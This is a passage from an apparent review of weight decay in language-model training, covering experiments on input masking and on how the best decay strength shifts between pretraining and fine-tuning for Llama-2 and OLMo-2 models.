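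The last row reports a test of whether input noise helps when the weight penalty is already strong. Xu and colleagues trained the ordinary model on each passage twice per step, once intact and once with up to half of its tokens hidden. The masked copy counted 0.4 times as much in the loss as the intact one. Over five random seeds, masking lowered the average loss by about 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and by about 0.03 for the two largest models. It also helped on computer code. They estimate that, when 200 to 400 million tokens are available, masking helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

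Decay and masking overlap to some extent, since strong decay helped diffusion models much less than ordinary ones. But masking still gave small, consistent gains when added to a well-tuned penalty. This suggests that the two do different things, because masking should have added little if decay worked only by imitating input noise. The comparison slightly favours masking, which required more computation per step, but Xu and colleagues did not retune λ after adding masking, and retuning might have increased the gain.

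### Decay chosen for later fine-tuning

The best λ for the first stage of training may not be the best for the finished model. Han and colleagues trained models from the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 families with different values of λ, then fine-tuned them by training them further on particular tasks. The table compares the λ that gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning with the λ that gave the best average result on six reasoning tasks afterwards.

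| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ before fine-tuning | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The trade-off is clearest in the OLMo-2 models trained on 140 tokens per parameter. Before fine-tuning, loss rose from 2.609 at λ = 0.1 to 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. After fine-tuning, the models with λ = 0.3 and 1.0 both did better on the reasoning tasks than the one with λ = 0.1.

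The better starting point for fine-tuning sometimes predicted the original text worse, which is hard to explain if weight decay acts as a prior that improves those predictions. The effective learning rate may explain this, since stronger decay leaves smaller weights, which the same fine-tuning step changes proportionally more. But stronger pretraining decay kept its advantage when Han and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and decay used to fine-tune the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model.

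Han and colleagues also found that stronger decay made it easier for a simple linear classifier to read the topic or sentiment of a passage from the model's internal activity. Stronger decay also lowered the rank of the product of the key and query matrices in the attention layers. A λ of 1.0 roughly halved that rank in the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, but the usual value of 0.1 left it almost full. The low-rank effect that Kobayashi and colleagues proved may therefore be weak at ordinary settings. Han and colleagues did not vary rank or internal structure independently of decay, so they cannot tell whether either one causes the better results after fine-tuning.
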